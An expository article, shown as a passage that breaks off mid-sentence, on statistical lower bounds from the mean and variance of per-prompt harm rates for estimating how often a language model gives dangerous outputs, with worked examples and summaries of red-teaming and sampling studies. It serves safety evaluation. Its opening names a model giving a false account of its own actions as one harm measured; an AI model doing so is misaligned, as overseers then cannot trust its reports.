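# Lower bounds on the chance of rare dangerous model outputs, from the mean and variance of sampled harm rates

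## What a developer measures when sampling a model for rare harm

Before releasing a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written prompt, its developer tries to find out how often it produces harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon or a false account of its own actions. Usually the developer sends the model many prompts and counts the harmful replies. A well-trained model gives few, and the count alone does not show whether a few prompts produce them often or many prompts produce them rarely. If the developer also knows how much the rate of harm varies from prompt to prompt, two classical inequalities from probability theory give a lower bound on the share of prompts that carry at least a given risk of harm.

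### Random outputs, judges and prompts

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) set out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the software always takes the most likely one.

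The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Each reply was labelled as refusal, partial help or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the label from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Random sampling doesn't explain all of the variation, since 5 to 12% of requests changed label even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes these changes to small arithmetic differences between runs on the same hardware and to noise in the labelling.

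A judge, either a person or more often another language model, labels each output harmful or harmless. Judges sometimes disagree, and in Larsen's study two of them gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies both saw, a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model agreed on 948 of 1,050 prompt–reply pairs, with a kappa of 0.72. Labeling errors matter more as harm gets rarer. If a model's true rate of harm is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the measured rate will be about one in a thousand, and nearly every recorded failure will be a false alarm. From here on, "harmful" means "judged harmful".

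The prompts are drawn from a population called the prompt distribution. It may be a benchmark of dangerous requests or a sample of ordinary traffic. A red team, a group of testers who try to provoke failures, also defines a prompt distribution. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the team as a process that generates inputs and examines how likely that process is to generate a catastrophic one. For ordinary traffic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user turns uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had a new model write another. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, using a language model as judge, and reported rates per 100,000 turns.

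A rate measured on one prompt distribution may not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, compares forecasts from recent private traffic with forecasts from the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts from private traffic differed from the rates later seen in deployment by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were only somewhat less accurate, but a benchmark of only dangerous requests is much further from everyday use, so a mean of 1% on it gives no direct estimate of the rate in deployment.

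### The harm rate, its mean and its variance

A prompt's harm rate, Q, is the probability that one sampled output to it is harmful, or equivalently the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that the judge would label harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk. Q can take any value from 0 to 1, but a single test result is either 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful), and one harmless result is compatible with almost any Q below 1.

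Testing a model on one reply per request can miss harmful replies that it would sometimes give. Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised to get past the model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but when they drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of harmful branches among the most likely continuations instead of sampling repeatedly. All four models it tested gave no harmful replies to 100 requests under greedy decoding, but the harmful probability was 0.004 for two of them and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

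Q depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, and the estimated harm rate often changed by orders of magnitude. For one question put to Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the highest estimate among its paraphrases was 0.0015.

Now let the prompt itself be a random draw from the prompt distribution. Q becomes a random quantity, and three averages describe it:

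- the mean harm rate, μ = E[Q], where E denotes the average over prompts;
- the second moment, m₂ = E[Q²];
- the variance of the harm rate, σ² = E[(Q − μ)²] = m₂ − μ².

The mean μ is the chance that one output to a random prompt is harmful. The second moment m₂ is the chance that two independent outputs to the same random prompt are both harmful, since for a given prompt that probability is Q², and m₂ is the average of Q² over prompts. The ratio m₂/μ is therefore the chance that a second output to the same prompt is harmful when the first one was.

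As a running example, suppose 10% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.1 and the rest have a harm rate of 0. Then μ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, m₂ = 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, and σ² = 0.001 − 0.01² = 0.0009. The standard deviation σ is 0.03, three times the mean. If a prompt drawn at random gives a harmful output, a second output from the same prompt has a 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 chance of being harmful, ten times the chance for a new random prompt.

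It is easy to compute the wrong variance here. The 0-or-1 labels have a variance of their own, μ(1 − μ), which is 0.0099 in the example. Of that, 0.0090 is the noise of sampling outputs, the average of Q(1 − Q), and only 0.0009 is difference between prompts. The label variance depends on the mean alone, as three populations with the same μ illustrate:

| Population of prompts | μ | m₂ | σ² | Variance of single labels |
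|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has Q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 10% have Q = 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |
| 1% have Q = 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

If a developer draws prompts independently and samples one output for each, the data from all three look the same, a series of labels that are each harmful with probability 0.01. The developer can start to tell the three apart only by sampling a second output for the same prompt.

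### What "the behaviour appears somewhere" can mean

Someone who says that a model's harmful behaviour appears "somewhere" may mean that some harmful output has a probability above zero, that a stated share of prompts have a harm rate above a stated threshold, or that at least one of a deployment's n outputs will be harmful.

Knowing that the probability of harm is above zero tells a developer almost nothing. The model gives each token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a non-zero probability. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it is also non-zero, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. A hundred-token reply in which each token has a chance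 of one in a million has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Nobody will ever sample it, but it still counts towards Q if the judge would label it harmful. Q is therefore above zero for every prompt, even for the safest model, as long as the judge would label some string harmful.

Practice departs from this in two ways. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format a token's exponential rounds to zero once its score falls about 103 below the top score (*Grokking or Glitching?*, 2026). That cutoff corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁵, too small to matter here. Truncated sampling is a bigger change. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In Hewitt and colleagues' formulation, tokens outside the set get a probability of exactly zero. *Decoding as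 Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that produces exact zeros without a separate cutoff rule.

Truncation makes some outputs impossible, but showing that a model cannot produce a given text is harder than it looks. Vieira and colleagues point out that many different token strings spell the same text, so a text is impossible only if every one of those strings includes an excluded token. The software also scales up the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one, which can raise the harm rate of a prompt whose harmful replies survive. A harm rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

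The zeros in the running example are a simplification for the same reason. At temperature 1 without truncation, they would be tiny positive numbers. If the prompts with zeros had a harm rate of 10⁻⁹ instead, the mean would move from 0.01 to 0.0100000009, and nothing later would change.

The behaviour frequency, as Jones and colleagues call it, is the share of prompts whose harm rate Q is above a threshold τ. What it tells a developer depends on τ. In the running example, it is 10% for any τ from zero up to just under 0.1, and 0% from 0.1 upwards. If the remaining prompts have tiny positive rates instead of zero, the share at τ = 0 jumps to 100%, while the share at τ = 0.05 stays at 10%. A threshold is easiest to interpret in terms of repeated tries. If a prompt has a harm rate of 0.05, a user who tries it twenty times independently has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful output.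 The mean and variance of Q give lower bounds on the behaviour frequency.

Jones and colleagues use "aggregate risk" for a different quantity, the chance of at least one harmful output in a deployment. For n prompts with harm rates Q₁ to Qₙ and one output each, it is one minus the product of the terms (1 − Qᵢ). If the prompts are independent draws from the prompt distribution, averaging over them gives 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, which does not depend on the variance. All three populations in the table therefore give a 63% chance of at least one harmful output in 100 fresh prompts, but the risk to a user who sends one prompt 100 times differs greatly between them. If Q = 0.01 everywhere, that user has the same 63% chance on any prompt. In the running example, 100 repeats are almost certain to produce harm on a tenth of prompts and never do on the others. The formula assumes independence, so dependence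 between samples changes the answer.

### Why the size of the deployment matters

If a model's mean harm rate is one in a million, a million independent queries will produce one harmful output on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but equate this chance with the expected count, which is a good approximation only when the count is well below 1. A test of 10,000 outputs, which is large for a benchmark, would have about a 1% chance of producing any harmful output.

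Deployments are far larger than a million queries. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI has since passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of one in a million means about 2,500 harmful replies daily. OpenAI does not expect its simulated deployments to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of a million samples would have just under a 10% chance of catching it. If the failure occurred once in ten million messages, ChatGPT's traffic would produce it about 250 times a day.

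There are four main ways to draw conclusions about rare harm from a limited test. The first puts the mean and variance of the sampled harm rates into the Paley–Zygmund inequality, or its sharper Cantelli form, to get a lower bound on the share of prompts above a threshold. The second requires only the number of harmful outputs in the sample, and gives an interval for the mean. The third fits a curve to the harm rates and extrapolates to the tail. Jones and colleagues fit the ten highest rates, while *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to all of them. The fourth, used by Angell and colleagues, samples outputs from an unsafe version of the model to find more harm, then reweights them to recover the original model's rate. The disagreements between these approaches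 are about whether a test can estimate the mean and variance well enough when harm is rare, what happens when many samples share a cause such as one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and how useful the mean and variance are when a few extreme prompts account for most of their value.

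## The case for using the mean and variance

With the Paley–Zygmund bound, a developer who knows only the mean μ and variance σ² of the harm rate can calculate a minimum share of prompts whose harm rate exceeds a given threshold. In the running example, μ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.0009, so the bound's sharper Cantelli form guarantees that at least 2.7% of prompts have a harm rate above 0.005. A user who sent any one of those prompts 200 times would have at least a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

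Fitting a curve gives a more definite answer, but the answer can be wrong. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the running example puts 23% of prompts above 0.005 and 2.4% above 0.1, while the true shares are 10% and zero. Insurers face the same difficulty with large claims. De Schepper and Heijnen (2006), in *Risk management under incomplete information*, treat the choice of model as a possible source of systematic bias in measured risk. They instead fix a few parameters of the distribution and accept bounds in place of a single answer. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, came to such bounds through manufacturing, where the bounds put an upper limit on the risk of making products outside the specification.

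The theorem doesn't assume independence between samples either, because it concerns a single prompt drawn at random. *Concentration Inequalities* (Karayel and Tan, 2023) contains a computer-checked proof whose only conditions on the random quantity are that it is never negative and that its square has a finite average. Q meets both because it lies between 0 and 1. Dependence between samples becomes a problem only when the developer estimates μ and σ² from data.

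### Old inequalities, new quantity

Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund published their inequality in 1932. Karayel and Tan cite a "note" from that year, presumably "A note on analytic functions in the unit circle", which is listed in Celebratio Mathematica's *Complete Bibliography* of Paley's work.

The other inequality is older. Bienaymé in 1853 and Chebyshev in 1867 independently proved a limit on the chance that a random quantity lies far from its mean in either direction. According to Ion and colleagues, Francesco Paolo Cantelli published a tighter limit for deviations in one direction in 1928, but *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) traces that result to an 1874 paper by Chebyshev.

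The connection between the two inequalities is poorly documented. According to a comment in *Theory Paley_Zygmund_Inequality*, the file with the computer-checked proof, Wikipedia unfortunately gives the improved form of Paley and Zygmund's bound without a citation. A change of variable turns that improved form into Cantelli's inequality, so the underlying result is at least as old as Cantelli's paper.

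Both bounds are standard mathematics, but no published evaluation of a language model appears to report either one for harm rates. The closest work is *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), which computes a lower bound on Q for one fixed prompt. Its program explores the tree of possible replies, in which every branch adds a token. When the program reaches text that the judge labels harmful, it adds the probability of that branch to a total. The prompt's harm rate is at least this total, because the unexplored branches can only add to it. To find harmful branches sooner, the program guides its search using a direction in the model's activations that is associated with harm. A poorly chosen direction weakens the bound but does not invalidate it.

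The forecasts of Jones and colleagues cover whole populations of prompts, but Nazeri and colleagues object that these forecasts are estimates with no theoretical guarantee. The two-moment bound also covers a population, and it is proven to hold if the mean and variance are right.

### Deriving the Paley–Zygmund bound

*A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* (Shalizi, 2021) presents the Paley–Zygmund inequality as the counterpart of a simpler one, Markov's. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large, since frequent large values would push up its mean. The Paley–Zygmund inequality limits how rare large values can be, since the mean would be lower if they were too rare.

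The proof has three steps. Let θ be a fraction between 0 and 1. Call a prompt "high" if its harm rate is above the threshold θμ and "low" otherwise, and let P be the share of high prompts.

First, split the mean into the parts that the two groups contribute:

μ = (contribution of low prompts) + (contribution of high prompts).

No low prompt has a rate above θμ, so the low prompts together contribute at most θμ to the mean. The high prompts therefore contribute at least (1 − θ)μ.

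The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits what the high prompts can contribute. It states that, for any two random quantities X and Y, the square of E[XY] is at most E[X²] × E[Y²]. Here X is Q, and Y is 1 for a high prompt and 0 for a low one. E[XY] is then the contribution of the high prompts, E[X²] is the second moment m₂, and E[Y²] is P, so the contribution is at most √(m₂P).

Finally, combine the two limits. Since (1 − θ)μ ≤ √(m₂P), squaring both sides and dividing by m₂ gives

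**P(Q > θμ) ≥ (1 − θ)²μ²/m₂.**

In the running example, 10% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.1 and the rest have a rate of 0, so μ²/m₂ = 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1. At θ = 0 the bound is 10%, exactly the share of prompts with a nonzero harm rate. At θ = 0.5 the factor (1 − θ)² is 0.25 and the bound falls to 2.5%, although the share of prompts above 0.005 is still 10%.

The bound at θ = 0 equals μ divided by m₂/μ, where m₂/μ is the chance that a second output from the same prompt is harmful, given that the first was. In the running example that chance is 10% and the overall harm rate μ is 1%, so at least a tenth of prompts must have a nonzero chance of producing a harmful output.

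The case θ = 0 is mainly useful for checking the formula. With an ordinary softmax every harm rate is above zero, so a developer learns nothing from a guarantee that at least 10% of prompts have a rate above zero. A small positive θ avoids this problem and lowers the floor only slightly. At θ = 0.1, the bound guarantees that at least 8.1% of prompts have a harm rate above 0.001, which excludes prompts with negligible rates.

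### The Cantelli form

Shalizi notes that the Paley–Zygmund inequality isn't always sharp. For some means and variances, the true share is larger than the bound in every distribution with those moments. The bound is loose because its proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the whole of Q, when only the part above the threshold matters.

Subtracting the threshold before applying Cauchy–Schwarz recovers the loss. The average of Q − θμ is (1 − θ)μ. Low prompts contribute zero or less to this average, so the high prompts again contribute at least (1 − θ)μ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their contribution is at most √(E[(Q − θμ)²] × P).

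The average of a squared distance from any point is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean to that point, so E[(Q − θμ)²] = σ² + (1 − θ)²μ². Squaring and rearranging as before gives

**P(Q > θμ) ≥ (1 − θ)²μ²/(σ² + (1 − θ)²μ²).**

The Cantelli bound has the same numerator as the Paley–Zygmund bound. The Paley–Zygmund denominator, m₂ = σ² + μ², is larger whenever θ is above 0, so the Cantelli bound is never worse. It also needs no extra information, so the only reason to prefer Paley–Zygmund is that its formula is shorter.

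Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance that a quantity falls k or more standard deviations below its mean at 1/(1 + k²). The threshold here is k = (1 − θ)μ/σ standard deviations below the mean, so taking the complement gives the formula above. For the running example at θ = 0.5, k is 0.005/0.03, or one sixth. At most 36/37 of prompts can then be at or below the threshold, which leaves at least 1/37, or about 2.7%, above it.

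The gain over 2.5% is small here because the variance is large compared with the squared mean. When harm rates are nearly equal across prompts, the gain is large, as the three populations from the previous section illustrate. All have μ = 0.01, and the threshold is half the mean, 0.005:

| Population of prompts | σ² | Paley–Zygmund bound | Cantelli form | True share above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
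| Every prompt has Q = 0.01 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% have Q = 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.0009 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 1% have Q = 1, the rest 0 | 0.0099 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1% |

The guaranteed share ranges from all prompts to one in 400, but in the last two rows the true share is about four times the bound.

### When the bound is exact

For most thresholds below the mean, a cleverer proof could not narrow that gap, because some population with the given mean and variance matches the bound exactly. Pinelis (2010), in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*, gives such a population with two values, and Ion and colleagues prove that no other distribution attains Cantelli's bound.

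Write t for the threshold θμ. In the extreme population, most prompts have a harm rate of exactly t, and the others share one higher rate, h:

- h = μ + σ²/(μ − t);
- the share of prompts with rate h is (μ − t)²/(σ² + (μ − t)²), which is the Cantelli form itself.

For the running example at θ = 0.5, t is 0.005 and h is 0.01 + 0.0009/0.005 = 0.19. If a model has a harm rate of 0.005 on 97.3% of prompts and 0.19 on the other 2.7%, its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0009, as in the running example, and only 2.7% of its prompts are above 0.005. This model cannot be ruled out from the mean and variance alone, so no valid floor based on them can be higher than 2.7%. At θ = 0, the same recipe gives the running example itself, with rates of 0 and 0.1, which is why the bound was exact there.

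A model that refuses nearly all dangerous requests but complies fairly often with one small class of them would have harm rates much like the two-point population above. The exact equality of rates within each group is artificial, but small differences would barely change the numbers. The common complaint that such bounds guard against absurd cases therefore has less force for harm rates. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, repeat the criticism that only "pathological" distributions, such as the two-point population, attain Chebyshev's inequality.

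Developers could get a stronger result by also assuming something about the distribution's shape. Gauss proved in 1823 that the two-sided limit falls to 4/9 of Chebyshev's for a distribution with a single peak at its centre, and Ion and colleagues extend this to one-sided limits and to peaks elsewhere. But assuming that harm rates have a single peak near zero, plausible as that may seem, would rule out a second cluster of prompts with high rates, which is what the developer is trying to find.

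There is one piece of information that the Cantelli form leaves out and that needs no modelling. A harm rate cannot exceed 1. If the formula for h gives a number above 1, the extreme population cannot exist and the true floor must be higher. This happens when

t > μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

In the running example, the limit is 0.0091, so the Cantelli form is the best possible for every threshold up to 91% of the mean. For the population in which 1% of prompts always produce harm, the limit is 0, so the Cantelli form is not the best possible at any positive threshold. At t = 0.005, attaining the bound would require a harm rate of 1.99, but a harm rate can't exceed 1.

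Beyond that limit, even a bound that ignores the variance does better. Low prompts have rates of at most t and high prompts have rates of at most 1, so μ ≤ t(1 − P) + P. Rearranging gives

P(Q > t) ≥ (μ − t)/(1 − t).

*Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) gives the general version, for any quantity with a known maximum, under the name "reverse Markov inequality". This bound is higher than the Cantelli bound exactly when h exceeds 1. For the population of always-harmful prompts, it raises the floor at a threshold of 0.005 from 0.25% to 0.50%, which is still half of the true 1%.

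### What the bound cannot show

The two-moment bound is only informative about a quantity that can take intermediate values. Suppose a developer applies it to a single label that is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the label's second moment equals its mean, μ. At θ = 0, the bound becomes μ²/μ = μ, so the chance of a harmful output is at least μ, which is already true because μ is defined as that chance. At higher values of θ, the bound is weaker.

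The same thing happens if a developer uses the variance of the pooled labels in place of σ². In the running example, the label variance is 0.0099, eleven times the variance of the harm rate, so the bound at θ = 0 drops from 10% to 1%. The bound is still valid, because overstating the variance can only lower the Cantelli form, but it gives no information beyond the mean.

Neither the Paley–Zygmund bound nor its Cantelli form gives any information for thresholds at or above the mean. The factor 1 − θ reaches zero at θ = 1, and the derivation fails beyond it. This is because both bounds apply to any non-negative quantity, including one with no upper limit, where a vanishingly small share of enormous values could supply all of the variance. A positive variance proves that some values are above the mean, but without an upper limit it sets no minimum on their share.

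A lower bound also cannot establish that harm is absent. At a threshold of 0.005 the lower bound is 2.7%, but the true share of prompts above the threshold could be 2.7%, the 10% of the running example, or 100%. An upper limit requires a different inequality, such as Markov's, P(Q ≥ t) ≤ μ/t. With a mean of 0.01, at most 20% of prompts can have a rate of 0.05 or more. If the variance is 0.0009, the best upper limit, which Roos and colleagues take from a 1995 paper by De Schepper and Heijnen, is 19%. Using the variance hardly lowers the limit here, and neither limit is close to zero.

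If μ is exactly 0, the numerator in both formulas is zero, so neither gives a positive lower bound. A real model's mean is almost never exactly zero, but its estimated mean often is. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 outputs will almost always find no harmful ones. The developer would then put a mean and variance of zero into the formula and get 0/0. This seriously limits a method meant for rare harm, because it gives a positive lower bound only after the test has found some harm.

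### Finding prompts with high harm rates

A developer often cares more about thresholds well above the mean. If the average harm rate over all prompts is 1%, for example, a malicious user can exploit a prompt with a rate of 10% much more easily than one with a rate of 0.5%. Because Q cannot exceed 1, the developer can also use the mean and variance to prove that prompts with rates well above the mean exist.

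The derivation takes only a few lines. Choose any threshold t between 0 and 1 and consider the product Q(Q − t). For a prompt with a harm rate below t, the product is negative or zero. For a prompt at or above t, it is at most 1 × (1 − t), because neither factor can exceed its value at Q = 1. The average of the product is therefore at most (1 − t) times the share of prompts at or above t. That average is also E[Q²] − tE[Q], or m₂ − tμ. It follows that

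**P(Q ≥ t) ≥ (m₂ − tμ)/(1 − t).**

Suppose μ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.005. Then m₂ = 0.005 + 0.0001 = 0.0051. For t = 0.1, the bound is (0.0051 − 0.001)/0.9 ≈ 0.0046, so at least about 0.46% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% or more. The developer could not conclude from the mean alone that any such prompt exists, since every prompt might have a harm rate of 1%.

The bound can be explained by considering which prompts produce harmful outputs. If we pick a harmful output at random, the prompt that produced it has an average harm rate of m₂/μ, or 0.51 in this example, because prompts with higher rates produce more of the harmful outputs. By the reverse Markov inequality, at least (0.51 − 0.1)/0.9, or 46%, of harmful outputs then come from prompts with rates of 10% or more. Since harmful outputs are 1% of all outputs and no prompt's harm rate can exceed 1, these prompts must make up at least 0.46%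 of the population. The bound is positive for every threshold below m₂/μ.

A larger variance raises this companion bound but lowers the Cantelli form. The table gives the best lower bound obtainable from the mean and variance for the running example and for the population with the larger variance, both of which have μ = 0.01.

| Threshold t | Floor with σ² = 0.0009 | Floor with σ² = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
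| 0.001 | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.005 | 2.7% | 0.51% |
| 0.01 (the mean) | 0.09% | 0.51% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.48% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02% |

Where the Cantelli form gives the best floor, a larger variance weakens the guarantee, because a few prompts with very high rates might produce most of the harm. Where the companion bound gives the best floor, which includes every threshold from the mean up to m₂/μ, a larger variance strengthens the guarantee, because such prompts must exist. With the smaller variance, the companion bound's floor at a threshold of 0.05 is only 0.05%, although 10% of prompts in the running example have a rate of 0.1. The companion bound is therefore most useful when harm is concentrated in prompts that produce it reliably. If every prompt produces harm either always or never, m₂ equals μ and the bound gives the exact share of always-harmful prompts at every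 threshold.

This bound also appears in earlier work, as the middle case of a three-part formula, with the maximum set to 1, that Roos and colleagues also credit to De Schepper and Heijnen. The Cantelli form applies up to t = μ − σ²/(1 − μ), the companion bound applies from there to t = μ + σ²/μ, and beyond that the best lower bound is zero. The second limit equals m₂/μ. Within its range, the companion bound is at least as good as the reverse Markov inequality. Hürlimann (2008), in *Extremal Moment Methods and Stochastic Orders*, traces the general problem of bounding a distribution from its range and moments to Chebyshev, Markov and Possé in the second half of the nineteenth century.

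Again, no higher floor is possible from the same information. In the example with σ² = 0.005 and t = 0.1, the worst case is a population in which 0.46% of prompts always produce harm, 5.4% have a harm rate of 0.1 and the remaining 94% have a rate of 0. This population has the right mean and variance, but only 0.46% of its prompts have a rate above 0.1. If the middle group's rate is moved slightly below 0.1 and the shares are adjusted slightly to match, the percentage of prompts at or above 0.1 is also close to 0.46%.

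Pinelis describes a method, going back to Chebyshev and Markov, for finding a lower bound on the share of prompts above the threshold. The method uses a step function that is 0 up to the threshold and 1 above it, and a parabola that never rises above the step. The parabola's average height depends only on the mean and variance, and the share of prompts above the threshold is at least that average. For the Cantelli form, the parabola touches the step at t and h. If h would exceed 1, the best parabola instead meets the step at 0, t and 1, and its formula is Q(Q − t)/(1 − t), the product used above.

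Roos and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between Q and μ, because extreme values affect it less. In the running example, this deviation is 0.018. Their formula gives a floor of 0.53% on the share of prompts with a harm rate of 0.05 or more, ten times what the variance gives. For rates of 0.005 or more, however, it gives 0.91%, while the variance gives 2.7%. The variance is also easier to estimate for language models. A developer can estimate its main term, m₂, by counting pairs of outputs to the same prompt that are both harmful. The mean absolute deviation has no equivalent count, since it depends on how far each prompt's unknown harm rate is from the mean.

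A developer has to be more careful not to overstate the variance when using the companion bound than when using the Cantelli form. Overstating it lowers the Cantelli form, so the result is weaker but still true. It raises the companion bound, even at thresholds below the mean, and can make the result false. Putting the label variance of 0.0099 from the running example into the companion bound would give the false result that 1% of prompts have a harm rate of at least 0.9, when no prompt in that population has a rate above 0.1.

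## The case for counting observed failures

A developer can learn a good deal about rare harm without knowing the variance. One confirmed harmful output proves that the model can produce such output, whichever distribution the prompt came from. The number of harmful outputs in a test gives an interval for the mean harm rate μ.

### An interval from a count

Suppose a developer draws n prompts independently, samples one output for each and finds that x of the outputs are harmful. Each output is harmful with probability μ, however much the harm rate varies between prompts, so x follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson published an exact interval for μ in 1934. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the value of μ that would give a 2.5% chance of x or more harmful outputs, and its upper end is the value that would give a 2.5% chance of x or fewer. In repeated tests, the interval contains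 μ at least 95% of the time.

In the running example, a test of 1,000 outputs has 10 failures on average, and 10 failures give an interval from 0.48% to 1.8%. A single failure in 1,000 gives an interval from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The developer then knows that the model can produce the harmful output, but knows its frequency only to within a factor of about 200.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is much worse for rare harm. If a test of 1,000 outputs has no failures, the interval contains only zero. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens 90% of the time, and the interval misses the true rate each time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that, for any fixed sample size, the interval's chance of containing the true rate approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero.

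For a lower bound on rare harm, the extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval is worth having. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the interval is often wider than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which uses a normal approximation. But they also calculate that the 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only 83.8% of the time when a test averages 0.1765 failures. At that rate there is a 16% chance of at least one failure, and a single failure is enough to put the Wilson interval's lower end at or above the true rate.

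Choosing a different confidence interval does not make up for observing too few failures. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compares four common intervals and finds that they perform similarly when precision is measured relative to the rate. To estimate a rate to within half its value, a developer needs to observe about 15 failures, which takes about 15 million outputs if the rate is one in a million.

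Nazeri and colleagues had the same shortage when they applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to one prompt. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful replies, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At temperature 1 they saw four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared. They therefore searched the tree of replies instead.

### When no output is harmful

A clean test still gives an upper limit. If the harm rate is μ, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small μ, ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical studies in 1983. (It is a one-sided limit. A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, and its upper end is about 3.7/n.)

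*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for samples above 30. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), works for any sample size. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a check of an AI evaluation method that had no false detections among 20 components. The exact upper limit on the false detection rate is 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%.

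If a test of 10,000 outputs finds no harmful ones, μ is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The test does not give a positive lower bound, because a rate of zero fits the data perfectly. The two-moment formula doesn't give one either, because it becomes 0/0. By Markov's inequality, if μ is at most 0.03%, at most 0.3% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% or more.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper limit may mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation. For example, applying an upper limit of 0.03% to 2.5 billion messages a day gives 750,000 harmful replies, but that figure reflects the size of the test more than the behaviour of the model. A model with 1,000 clean outputs would look a hundred times more dangerous than an identical model with 100,000. The paper recommends starting from a prior distribution that includes everything already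 known about the rate, then updating it with the data. For a new model and a harm that nobody has yet observed, such a prior may be little more than a guess.

### How much a clean result should change a developer's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a more dangerous one. The comparison is between an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction, usually 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it at the elevated rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

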